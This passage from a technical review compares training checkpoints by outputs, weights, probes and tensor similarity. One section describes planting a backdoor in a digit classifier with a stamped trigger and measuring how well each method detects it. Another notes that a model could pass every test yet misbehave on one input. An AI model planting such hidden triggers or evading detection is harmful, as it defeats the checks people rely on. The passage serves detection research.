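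The formula uses the variance of the differences, although KL divergence is defined as an average. The connection comes from the fact that each model's probabilities must add up to one over all possible texts. Write d for the log-likelihood of a text under model j minus its log-likelihood under model i. If model i generates the texts, then

E[eᵈ] = Σ pᵢ(x) · pⱼ(x)/pᵢ(x) = Σ pⱼ(x) = 1

For small d, eᵈ is about 1 + d + d²/2, so E[d] must be about −½E[d²]. The KL divergence, −E[d], is therefore about half the average squared difference. This is also about half the variance, because E[d]² is much smaller than E[d²]. Oyama and colleagues prove the general result for texts from a distribution close to both models, so nobody has to generate text from each pair of models. Scoring a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 texts took about 10 minutes on one graphics card.

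The method misses any gain that is the same on every text in the sample. If the later checkpoint had gained 2 nats on every text, the second step would have removed the whole gain and the distance would have been zero. No model can gain 2 nats on all possible texts, because that would multiply its total probability by e², or about 7.4. But it can gain on every text in the sample by moving probability from texts outside it. Suppose an early checkpoint puts half its probability on gibberish, and a later one moves that half to real texts, doubling the probability of each. Every real text gains log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence of the later checkpoint from the earlier one is also 0.69 nats, but the distance computed from a sample of real texts would be zero.

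Researchers can recover the missing part by also comparing the averages:

‖ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ‖² = ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² + N(ℓ̄ᵢ − ℓ̄ⱼ)²

If the model gains 2 nats on each of four texts, the left side is 16, the first term on the right is 0 and the second is 4 × 2² = 16. The first term measures how unevenly the model's likelihoods changed across the texts, and the second measures how much the model improved on the sample as a whole.

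### How large are the differences?

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied the method to training checkpoints. They used the same 10,000 texts, which come from the Pile, the collection that Pythia's developers trained it on, and average 972 bytes each. The checkpoints came from Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, plus seven more seeds of the smallest. The table gives median divergences in bits per byte, and 1 nat per text is about 0.0015 of these units:

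| Comparison | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Final Pythia-410m models from different seeds | 0.12 |
| A fine-tuned model and its base model | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Final Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
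| Random pairs of models | 2.2 |

Late in training, consecutive Pythia checkpoints typically differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, compared with about 0.1 between seeds. Pythia's learning rate falls over most of the run, so consecutive checkpoints would become more similar even if the model hadn't finished learning.

The measure also helped find faulty runs. Seeds 3 and 4, which had loss spikes, were much further from the other seeds than the other seeds were from one another, so Kishino and colleagues left them out. However, they found a damaged checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model by comparing weights. The distances from step 116,000 to the checkpoints on either side were abnormally large, probably because the file hadn't saved properly. Raw weight comparisons can still be useful when nobody needs to interpret the weights.

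These divergences are better for ranking differences than for measuring their exact size. Pythia-410m and Pythia-6.9b are 1.7 bits per byte apart by this method. Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the texts, the lowest average loss any model could reach, at about 0.71 bits per byte. If the larger model were close to that limit, a distance of 1.7 would mean the smaller one had a loss of about 2.4, which is far too high for a model of its size trained on this collection.

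The estimate can be too high because small differences add up over a text. Suppose one model matches the true distribution, and another is 0.1 nats per token worse on code but equally good on everything else. If half the texts are code and every text has 250 tokens, the second model loses 25 nats on each code text and nothing on the others. Its true divergence averages 12.5 nats per text. The variance of the differences is 12.5², or about 156, and the formula gives half of that, 78 nats, which is more than six times too high. Oyama and colleagues warn that the approximation gets worse when models don't match the distribution of the texts. For 287 models, they found a correlation of 0.90 between their distances and more direct estimates of divergence. This supports the ranking, but the correlation would be the same if every estimate were six times too high.

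Systematic shifts may also explain the surprisingly high figure for 8-bit rounding. Within each of three model families, rounding moved the models in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.98. If rounding makes a model slightly worse on the same kinds of text each time, the variance formula will exaggerate the effect.

Choosing different texts from the same collection has little effect on the divergences between checkpoints. When Kishino and colleagues drew 10,000 new texts, the divergences between Pythia-410m checkpoints had a correlation of 0.99 with the original values. But they also removed the 300 texts whose likelihoods had changed most between consecutive checkpoints, some of which were meaningless strings of repeated symbols. They chose 300 because removing more made little difference to how the divergences varied. This is a reasonable way to deal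 with meaningless texts, but it also makes the outputs look more stable because it removes the texts that changed most.

### Do weights drift while outputs stay put?

Kishino and colleagues' main claim about training is that Pythia's weights keep moving long after its outputs have nearly settled. They took the checkpoint at step 120,000 and measured how the squared distance from it grew over the next 10,000 steps. They did this for the weights and again for the coordinates q, fitting a power law to each:

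squared distance ∝ (t − t₀)ᶜ

The exponent c describes the kind of movement. It is 2 for steady movement in a straight line and 1 for a random walk, where each step ignores the earlier ones. If something only jitters around a fixed point, c is about 0. The last two columns show how much each fitted curve grows between 1,000 and 10,000 steps after the start:

| Model size | Exponent for weights | Exponent for outputs | Growth in squared weight distance | Growth in output distance |
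|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 1B | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.8B | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 6.9B | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3 times | 2.1 times |

When Kishino and colleagues used likelihoods instead of their logarithms, the exponents changed by at most 0.01, so taking logarithms doesn't explain the gap between weights and outputs. The gap was smaller early in training, when the exponents were about 1.2 for weights and 0.8 for outputs. The exponent for outputs rises with model size, so the outputs of models larger than these may be less settled.

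Kishino and colleagues explain the gap by "folding". They argue that checkpoints far apart in weight space can be close together in output space, because swapping hidden units doesn't change the function. If so, much of the late drift would be relabelling. Their measurements don't show this, because they compared the raw weights without aligning them first. The drift could be along symmetries, or it could change the function in ways that have little effect on the probabilities of these texts.

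Reordering is an unlikely cause, since the image classifiers discussed earlier showed little sign of it late in training. Continuous symmetries, such as a change of coordinates inside a head, could produce gradual drift. But in Pythia-410m, the continuous symmetries of the heads and the residual stream span only about 3 million independent directions, less than 1% of its roughly 405 million parameters. If the weights drifted equally in every direction, less than 1% of the squared distance would come from symmetries. Adam could move the weights more along symmetries than along other directions. One way to test this is to repeat the analysis with the QK and OV products after fitting a rotation of the residual stream. If the distances between checkpoints' products levelled off as the distances between their outputs did, relabelling would be a much better explanation.

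A simple model produces similar exponents without any folding. Suppose a network has one weight that strongly affects its outputs and a thousand that hardly affect them. Noise moves all the weights, but the loss gradient keeps returning the first one to its best value, while the others drift randomly. The squared weight distance grows in proportion to time because the thousand drifting weights dominate it. The output distance depends mostly on the first weight, so it barely grows once that weight has had time to fluctuate. The exponents are therefore close to 1 for the weights and 0 for the outputs, even if the output is a linear function of the weights.

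Kishino and colleagues then divide the output exponent by the weight exponent, which gives about 0.2. They interpret this as a Hölder exponent, which is 1 for a smooth function and lower for rougher ones. But Pythia is built from smooth functions, so a small enough change in its weights always changes its outputs roughly in proportion. Oyama and colleagues also found a smooth relationship between weights and outputs in another model family, Llama 2. They blended the weights of three versions in 36 different proportions, and the grid of blends remained continuous in output space. The ratio of 0.2 therefore probably reflects how training moves the weights. Kishino and colleagues caution that it describes only the path training took, and they call their analysis of causes preliminary.

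An exponent measures how fast a quantity grows, not how large it is. If one squared distance grows from 1 to 8 while another grows from 100 to 160, the second has the lower exponent but is far larger. Weight distance and KL divergence also have different units, so their exponents can't show that the weights moved more than the outputs.

The divergences themselves show more clearly how much the outputs changed. In Pythia-410m, steps 100,000 and 101,000 were 0.023 bits per byte apart. If the exponent of 0.15 held for the remaining 43,000 steps, the divergence from step 100,000 to the end of training would be about 0.04, while different seeds ended about 0.11 apart. This rough extrapolation suggests that by step 100,000 the model's outputs were already closer to its own final outputs than to those of another seed. So the evidence for stable outputs late in training is fairly good, though it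 is unclear why the weights keep drifting.

### Do different networks learn along the same path?

Output comparisons can also show whether different networks change in the same way during training. Before log-likelihood vectors were introduced, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) studied this with image classifiers in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, seed and other settings, and saved about 70 checkpoints from each. Dropping some failed runs left 151,407 checkpoints.

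They described each checkpoint by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes for every training image. To compare checkpoints u and v, they used the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the images:

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pᵤ(c) pᵥ(c))

For one image and two classes, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) give −log(√0.45 + √0.05), or about 0.11. Identical predictions give 0.

Networks learn at different speeds, so comparing two runs at the same step could make them look different even if they followed the same path. Mao and colleagues therefore compared runs at equal progress. They drew the shortest path in prediction space from "ignorance", where every class has equal probability, to "truth", where the correct class has probability 1. A checkpoint's progress is the position of the point on that path nearest to its predictions.

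With 50,000 images and ten classes, the predictions could vary in 450,000 dimensions, but a three-dimensional map captured 76% of the structure in the distances between checkpoints, and a 50-dimensional map captured 98%. Architecture affected a network's path most, followed by the optimiser, while runs that differed only in their initial weights followed very similar paths. A larger residual network took much the same path as a smaller one but moved along it faster. Networks that had first learned random labels quickly joined the path of the others once they began to learn the correct labels.

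Some of this similarity follows from the setup. Nearly all the networks started with predictions close to chance, and most ended with almost no errors on the training images, so their paths had nearly the same start and end. They could still have taken different routes, but they all stayed well away from the shortest path. Mao and colleagues suggest this may be because networks learn easy images first.

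Test images are a harder check, because the networks didn't all end up with the same answers. Three dimensions still captured 63% of the structure, but the paths of different architectures were further apart. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models, which are easier to analyse, to argue that the task itself makes the paths low-dimensional. If that is right, two networks can follow similar paths because they are learning the same task, even if their internals differ.

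### Shared phases in language models

Language models also seem to pass through common stages. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. To test the effect of architecture directly, they trained a Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV with six seeds each. Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running state and don't use attention heads of the kind discussed here. Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order.

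At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues measured the log-probability the model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences that weren't in its training data. They then fitted a regression to predict those log-probabilities from three simple properties: how common the word is, how likely it is given the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the words before it. They call the second property the 5-gram probability. The weights the regression gave to these properties changed in three phases:

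1. The influence of word frequency rises sharply, while the 5-gram probability has no positive effect. The similarity of meaning also starts to matter.
2. The influence of frequency falls and that of the 5-gram probability rises.
3. The changes slow down, and the weights begin to stabilise.

All the models went through these phases, though at different times. Frequency lost more of its influence in larger models than in smaller ones. When frequency's influence was at its peak, the three properties explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probability, depending on the model. Unlike KL divergence, which measures only how far a model's outputs have moved, these phases also describe what changed. Researchers can look for them in a model with no attention heads.

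From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from the three architectures correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. Some of this correlation is expected, because some words are much easier to predict than others, and any two models that have learned word frequencies will give similar probabilities to many of them. The Mamba and RWKV runs also stopped after 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Pythia reaches that token count near step 1,000 of 143,000, before the name-mover head in Pythia-160m acquired its role. The comparison across architectures therefore covers early training, not the late drift that Kishino and colleagues measured.

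The simple properties also explain less as models improve. In the largest Pythia models, the share of variation these properties explained fell towards 50% in the third phase, when the models were beginning to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the larger models had started to use more complex cues, which the regression doesn't describe.

### The argument from complexity

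Other researchers prefer higher-level analysis for reasons unrelated to symmetries. The essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that neural networks are complex systems, which people rarely understand by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of a modern model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave almost everything out. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that it will leave out the unusual cases in which dangerous behaviour is most likely.

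They also point to interpretability's record. DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that it should receive fewer resources.

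The argument about size is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. Explaining how a model picks the right name in the sentence about John and Mary requires describing only one behaviour, and that description can be short even if the model is huge. Tigges and colleagues' three-step description continued to fit Pythia-160m as individual heads changed roles, which is some support for working at a higher level, but they found it by studying heads.

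Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering rather than output comparison. This method, which Hendrycks has used in his own work, looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. It avoids the problem of deciding what a single neuron or head does, but the patterns still depend on the model's internal coordinates. If the residual stream rotates during training, as McCann's results suggest it did in Pythia-70m, the direction that represents a concept may differ between step 3,000 and step 143,000. A researcher would have to align the two checkpoints, or find the direction again, before concluding that the model had changed how it represents the concept.

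## What do comparisons of outputs miss?

Suppose one network has memorised the sum of every pair of numbers below 100, and another has learned to add. Both give the right answer for all those pairs, so a test limited to them can't show that the first network will fail on 250 + 250. The outputs also don't show that one network looks up the answer while the other works it out, and this difference exists even if nobody ever asks about larger numbers. More varied tests can reveal the first network's failure, but not how either network gets its answers.

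### Inputs that nobody tested

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the first problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

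Their simplest example is an epidemic. Infected people pass on a disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%.

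D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes and differ only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they use. The models did about equally well on British people, the group they were trained on, but their performance varied far more on other people. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

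These models had equal scores, which is weaker than having equal outputs. Two image classifiers that are each 76% accurate could disagree on up to 48% of the images. Comparing outputs item by item, for example with log-likelihood vectors, can detect that disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues also found the differences by comparing performance on other inputs, so their results support testing models more widely rather than looking inside them.

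In *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, Glukhov (2026) argues that one different answer shows two models aren't equivalent, but no number of matching answers can show that they are. The models might differ on the next input, and someone could deliberately build a model that passes every known test and misbehaves on one particular input. Glukhov thinks internal structure can't determine whether two models are the same either, because many sets of weights give the same function. People who call two models the same should therefore say which inputs and what tolerance they mean, or which internal differences they are ignoring.

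Two networks with different weights can still compute the same function. If a symmetry turns one set of weights into the other, as with the two small ReLU networks described earlier, the functions are the same on every input. Comparing weights can therefore sometimes show that two networks are equivalent, while comparing outputs could only show that they aren't.

A finite number of tests can also prove that two functions are equal if we know a limit on how complicated the functions can be. For example, two quadratics in x that agree at three different points are equal everywhere. Such a limit is hard to use with an ordinary network but easy to use with one built from polynomials.

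### Comparing networks as polynomials

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use such networks to define a measure called tensor similarity. The basic component is a bilinear layer:

f(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

L, R and D are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and x includes an extra entry fixed at 1. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU to one sum. A unit might compute (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂), which multiplies out to 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂². The layer is therefore a quadratic polynomial, and stacking layers gives polynomials of higher degree. Attention becomes polynomial too if we drop the softmax and multiply two attention patterns entry by entry.

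The layer's coefficients form a tensor, which here is a table of numbers with three indices:

A_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk

The sum runs over the hidden units, so their order makes no difference. If a unit's weights in L double and its weights in D halve, the changes cancel. One ambiguity remains because x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁. A unit with left weights (1, 0) and right weights (0, 1) puts its coefficient in row 1, column 2. Swapping the two sets of weights moves the coefficient to row 2, column 1. The unit computes x₁x₂ either way, but the two tables have a cosine similarity of 0.

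Symmetrising fixes this by averaging each entry with its mirror image. Both tables then have ½ in each of the two places, and their similarity is 1. For a single layer, the symmetrised tensor and the polynomial determine each other, so symmetrising removes all the weight symmetries without searching for an alignment.

Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity between two such tensors. For single layers, it equals 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's on every possible input. No finite set of tests can guarantee this for an ordinary network. Two classifiers with a similarity of 1 can still assign different probabilities. For example, doubling a classifier's logits from (2, 0) to (4, 0) raises the first class's probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

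The guarantee covers the function a network computes, not how the network computes it. A network can compute x₁x₂ with one hidden unit, or as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² with two, and these two networks can have a similarity of 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues intend this, because they don't want the score to depend on whether a computation is done by one neuron or several. But the score therefore can't be used to verify that two networks have what they call "identical internal logic".

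Symmetrising the whole tensor of a deep network would take too much computation, so their algorithm symmetrises each layer separately. A score of 1 still proves that the functions match up to a positive factor, but networks with the same function may now score less than 1. For instance, one network could compute x₁² and x₂² and then multiply them, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but the algorithm gives them a similarity of 0.

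### Results on a backdoor and on training checkpoints

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial network, a network that had memorised the training examples, and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples had jumped to nearly 100%. Its loss also kept falling until near the end of training, so an output measure more sensitive than accuracy would have shown that learning hadn't finished.

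The next experiment involved a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. To plant one in a network that reads house numbers in photographs, the researchers stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled all of those images "9". The trained network classified 96% of stamped images as a 9 and was still 81% accurate on ordinary test images.

To measure how clearly each method detected the change, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides:

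| What they compared | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew about the diamond. Tensor similarity needed no images and also pointed to the affected digit. To use it to detect harmful changes, a researcher would have to know how large a difference harmless training produces. In a related experiment, the part of the tensor for digit 9 stayed similar after an extra stage of training on unchanged data, which is some evidence that the difference is small.

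The last experiment followed a language model with two attention layers and 2.9 million parameters through 101 checkpoints. Existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several blocks with sharp boundaries. The model's ability to predict common word sequences also kept changing through most of training, which supports the finding that the model was still developing. But nobody knows independently where the boundaries should be, so the sharper blocks aren't necessarily more accurate.

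### What tensor similarity costs

The method requires a different architecture, so researchers can't apply it to the Pythia checkpoints. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that polynomial networks perform about as well as standard ones, but acknowledge that most leading models use components that prevent the calculation.

It also requires an assumption about inputs. The researchers weight the polynomial's terms so that, for a single layer, the score measures how well two networks' outputs agree on Gaussian noise, in which every input entry is an independent draw from a bell curve. They can calculate this score exactly without running the networks. The choice of noise affects how much each difference between the functions counts, but it makes no difference if the functions are equal up to a positive factor.

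This is a problem for text, because a language model's input represents each token as a vector of zeros with a single 1. The functions x₁ and x₁² are equal whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, but their similarity on Gaussian noise is 0. Two models could therefore agree on every possible text and still have a low tensor similarity, because it can count differences on inputs that can never occur. Ordinary output comparisons instead miss differences on untested inputs.

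Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the assumption on small networks that had to find the second-largest of four numbers. They drew the numbers in nine ways and measured the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity. It was above 0.9 in eight cases but 0.61 in the ninth, where the fourth number was always −10. The network never needed to choose that number, so many of its weights hardly affected the answer. Language models may be more like the ninth case, because most of the vectors they could process never arise from text.

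They also concede that comparing raw weight matrices might work within one training run, where updates don't arbitrarily reshuffle the weights. This fits the earlier evidence that image classifiers rarely reorder their neurons late in training. But raw weights gave a weak signal in their experiments. One likely reason is that cosine similarity between weights doesn't account for how much each weight affects the outputs.

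### Changes that the loss doesn't show

The best-known case of hidden progress during training is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, and quite suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that also learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and worked out how the finished network finds a + b:

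1. It represents each number as an angle, using the sine and cosine of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113 for five values of k, which are its key frequencies.
2. It combines these with identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v, which give the sine and cosine of the combined angle.
3. It scores each possible answer c with a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct, and the waves partly cancel when it isn't.

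When the researchers removed everything except the key frequencies from the final network's logits, its loss fell by 70%, which is good evidence that they had identified the main mechanism. They then calculated the loss throughout training, once with only those frequencies and once without them. They used the training examples for the second measure because removing the frequencies should harm the general method but leave memorised answers mostly intact.

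| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Loss using only key frequencies | Training loss without key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training examples, stays high on new ones | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat on both | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on new examples | Continues to fall | Levels off |

Between epochs 2,000 and 9,000, the network was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the general method, but comparing only the ordinary loss at those two epochs would have shown little sign of this. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which favours the general method because that method needs smaller weights.

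However, both of their special measures are computed from the logits, so the network's outputs were changing while its loss stayed flat. Grokking is therefore a good argument against relying on loss or accuracy alone, but a weaker one against comparing outputs in more detail. The researchers needed to look inside the network only to learn which patterns to look for in its outputs.

They could learn this only after training finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This approach has the same weakness as choosing an attention head at the end of training and tracing it back. If the network had temporarily used five other frequencies, a measure based on the final five could have missed them. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict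 when the sudden improvement will come, and that their measures are specific to small networks on this task.

### When outputs change but probes don't

Outputs can also change while a particular internal measurement stays about the same. Two recent studies found this with probes trained to read information from a model's activations. They scored the probes with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

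*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints. By step 1,000, probes could read the target information with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The models' answers caught up much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, an AUROC based on the answer's logit rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. Tracking only the probes would have missed most of this improvement.

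The probes' early success may be weak evidence of learning. If the words in the prompt determine the target, a probe might be able to read it even from an untrained network. Repeating the test at step 0 would show how much the models had learned by step 1,000, the first checkpoint in the study.

Xun also tested whether the information the probe had found affected the answer, by pushing the activations in the probe's direction and comparing the effect with that of random pushes of the same size. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than chance would explain. Four early checkpoints got significantly worse and one got better, though chance alone would produce about two significant results in 48 tests. The result is least informative for the two largest models, where every effect was smaller than the study's estimate of its own noise.

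The study's other measurements depend on scale. The activations' typical size along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold during training. Xun interprets this as the model representing the information more strongly but using it less. As with the head that Dahiya and Blondin tracked, however, the whole residual stream may have grown, and a push of fixed size would then have less effect. Xun also preregistered two tests of whether the onset of control shifts with model size or training time, and both were indeterminate. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models found the same pattern, but more weakly.

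In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for correct final answers without judging its reasoning. They followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of this training on school arithmetic problems. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is a difference of only three of the 128 problems tested.

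To see whether the model's reasoning had changed, Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes to detect them. For one type of mistake, adding 3 to a number, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than its margin of error. Two other types of mistake gave similarly flat results. Another probe, meant to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but was close to chance at the intermediate steps. They conclude that training changed how the model chose its answer but not how it represented mistakes.

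The second probe matters because a new probe trained at each checkpoint can keep the same score even if the information moves to a different direction. A large rotation would usually also shift the average activation, which the second probe should have detected. The evidence that this representation did not move is therefore fairly good, but it covers one small model, one task and a gain of about three percentage points. A model can also get better at arithmetic without getting better at noticing planted mistakes.

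The outputs changed in both studies, so something inside the models must have changed too, even though the error probes and readability probes didn't detect it. So a flat internal measurement, like a flat loss, doesn't show that the computation stayed the same.

### Finding the change first, then explaining it

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues propose using both kinds of evidence in sequence. Researchers first check whether a measure of behaviour changes by more than a set threshold between two consecutive versions of a model. If it does, they then explain the difference between the two versions, including how the update caused it. The paper's ten requirements include measuring both versions in the same way, checking that the explanation is specific to this update, and testing it by intervening in the model.

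Their main example is a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that they trained further on bad medical advice. Before this training, it recommended immediate care 29% of the time on 93 prompts about urgent symptoms. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in that rate was 9 to 29 percentage points, and the central estimate exceeded their threshold of 10 points. As a placebo, they trained another copy on correct advice in the same way, and its rate didn't change significantly.

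The two versions' activations differed most in the third-to-last layer. When Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the altered model's activations there with the original model's, the altered model's rate of urgent recommendations rose by 11.8 points. The reverse replacement lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. Replacing activations in an early layer had no significant effect. This shows that much of the relevant change had happened by the third-to-last layer, but not necessarily in that layer, because replacing activations there also overwrites what earlier layers contributed.

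Comparing the versions also revealed drops in activity that studying the altered model alone would have missed. Of the 20 internal features whose activity changed most, eight had become less active, including one for confusion and mood symptoms. None of those eight was among the altered model's 20 most active features.

These comparisons are easier than comparisons between models trained from different seeds, because the second version started from the first one's weights and received only a limited update. The researchers could therefore replace activations without first aligning the models.

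Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that behavioural tests aren't enough because they describe a change without explaining it, so researchers can't use them to anticipate future changes or work out how to reverse this one. But their procedure starts with a behavioural test, so it would miss a backdoor that none of the test prompts triggers. It would also miss gradual changes like those in grokking until the chosen measure moved. Ciaperoni and colleagues partly allow for this by asking researchers to go back through intermediate checkpoints and find when the causes first appeared, which is possible only if someone has saved those checkpoints.
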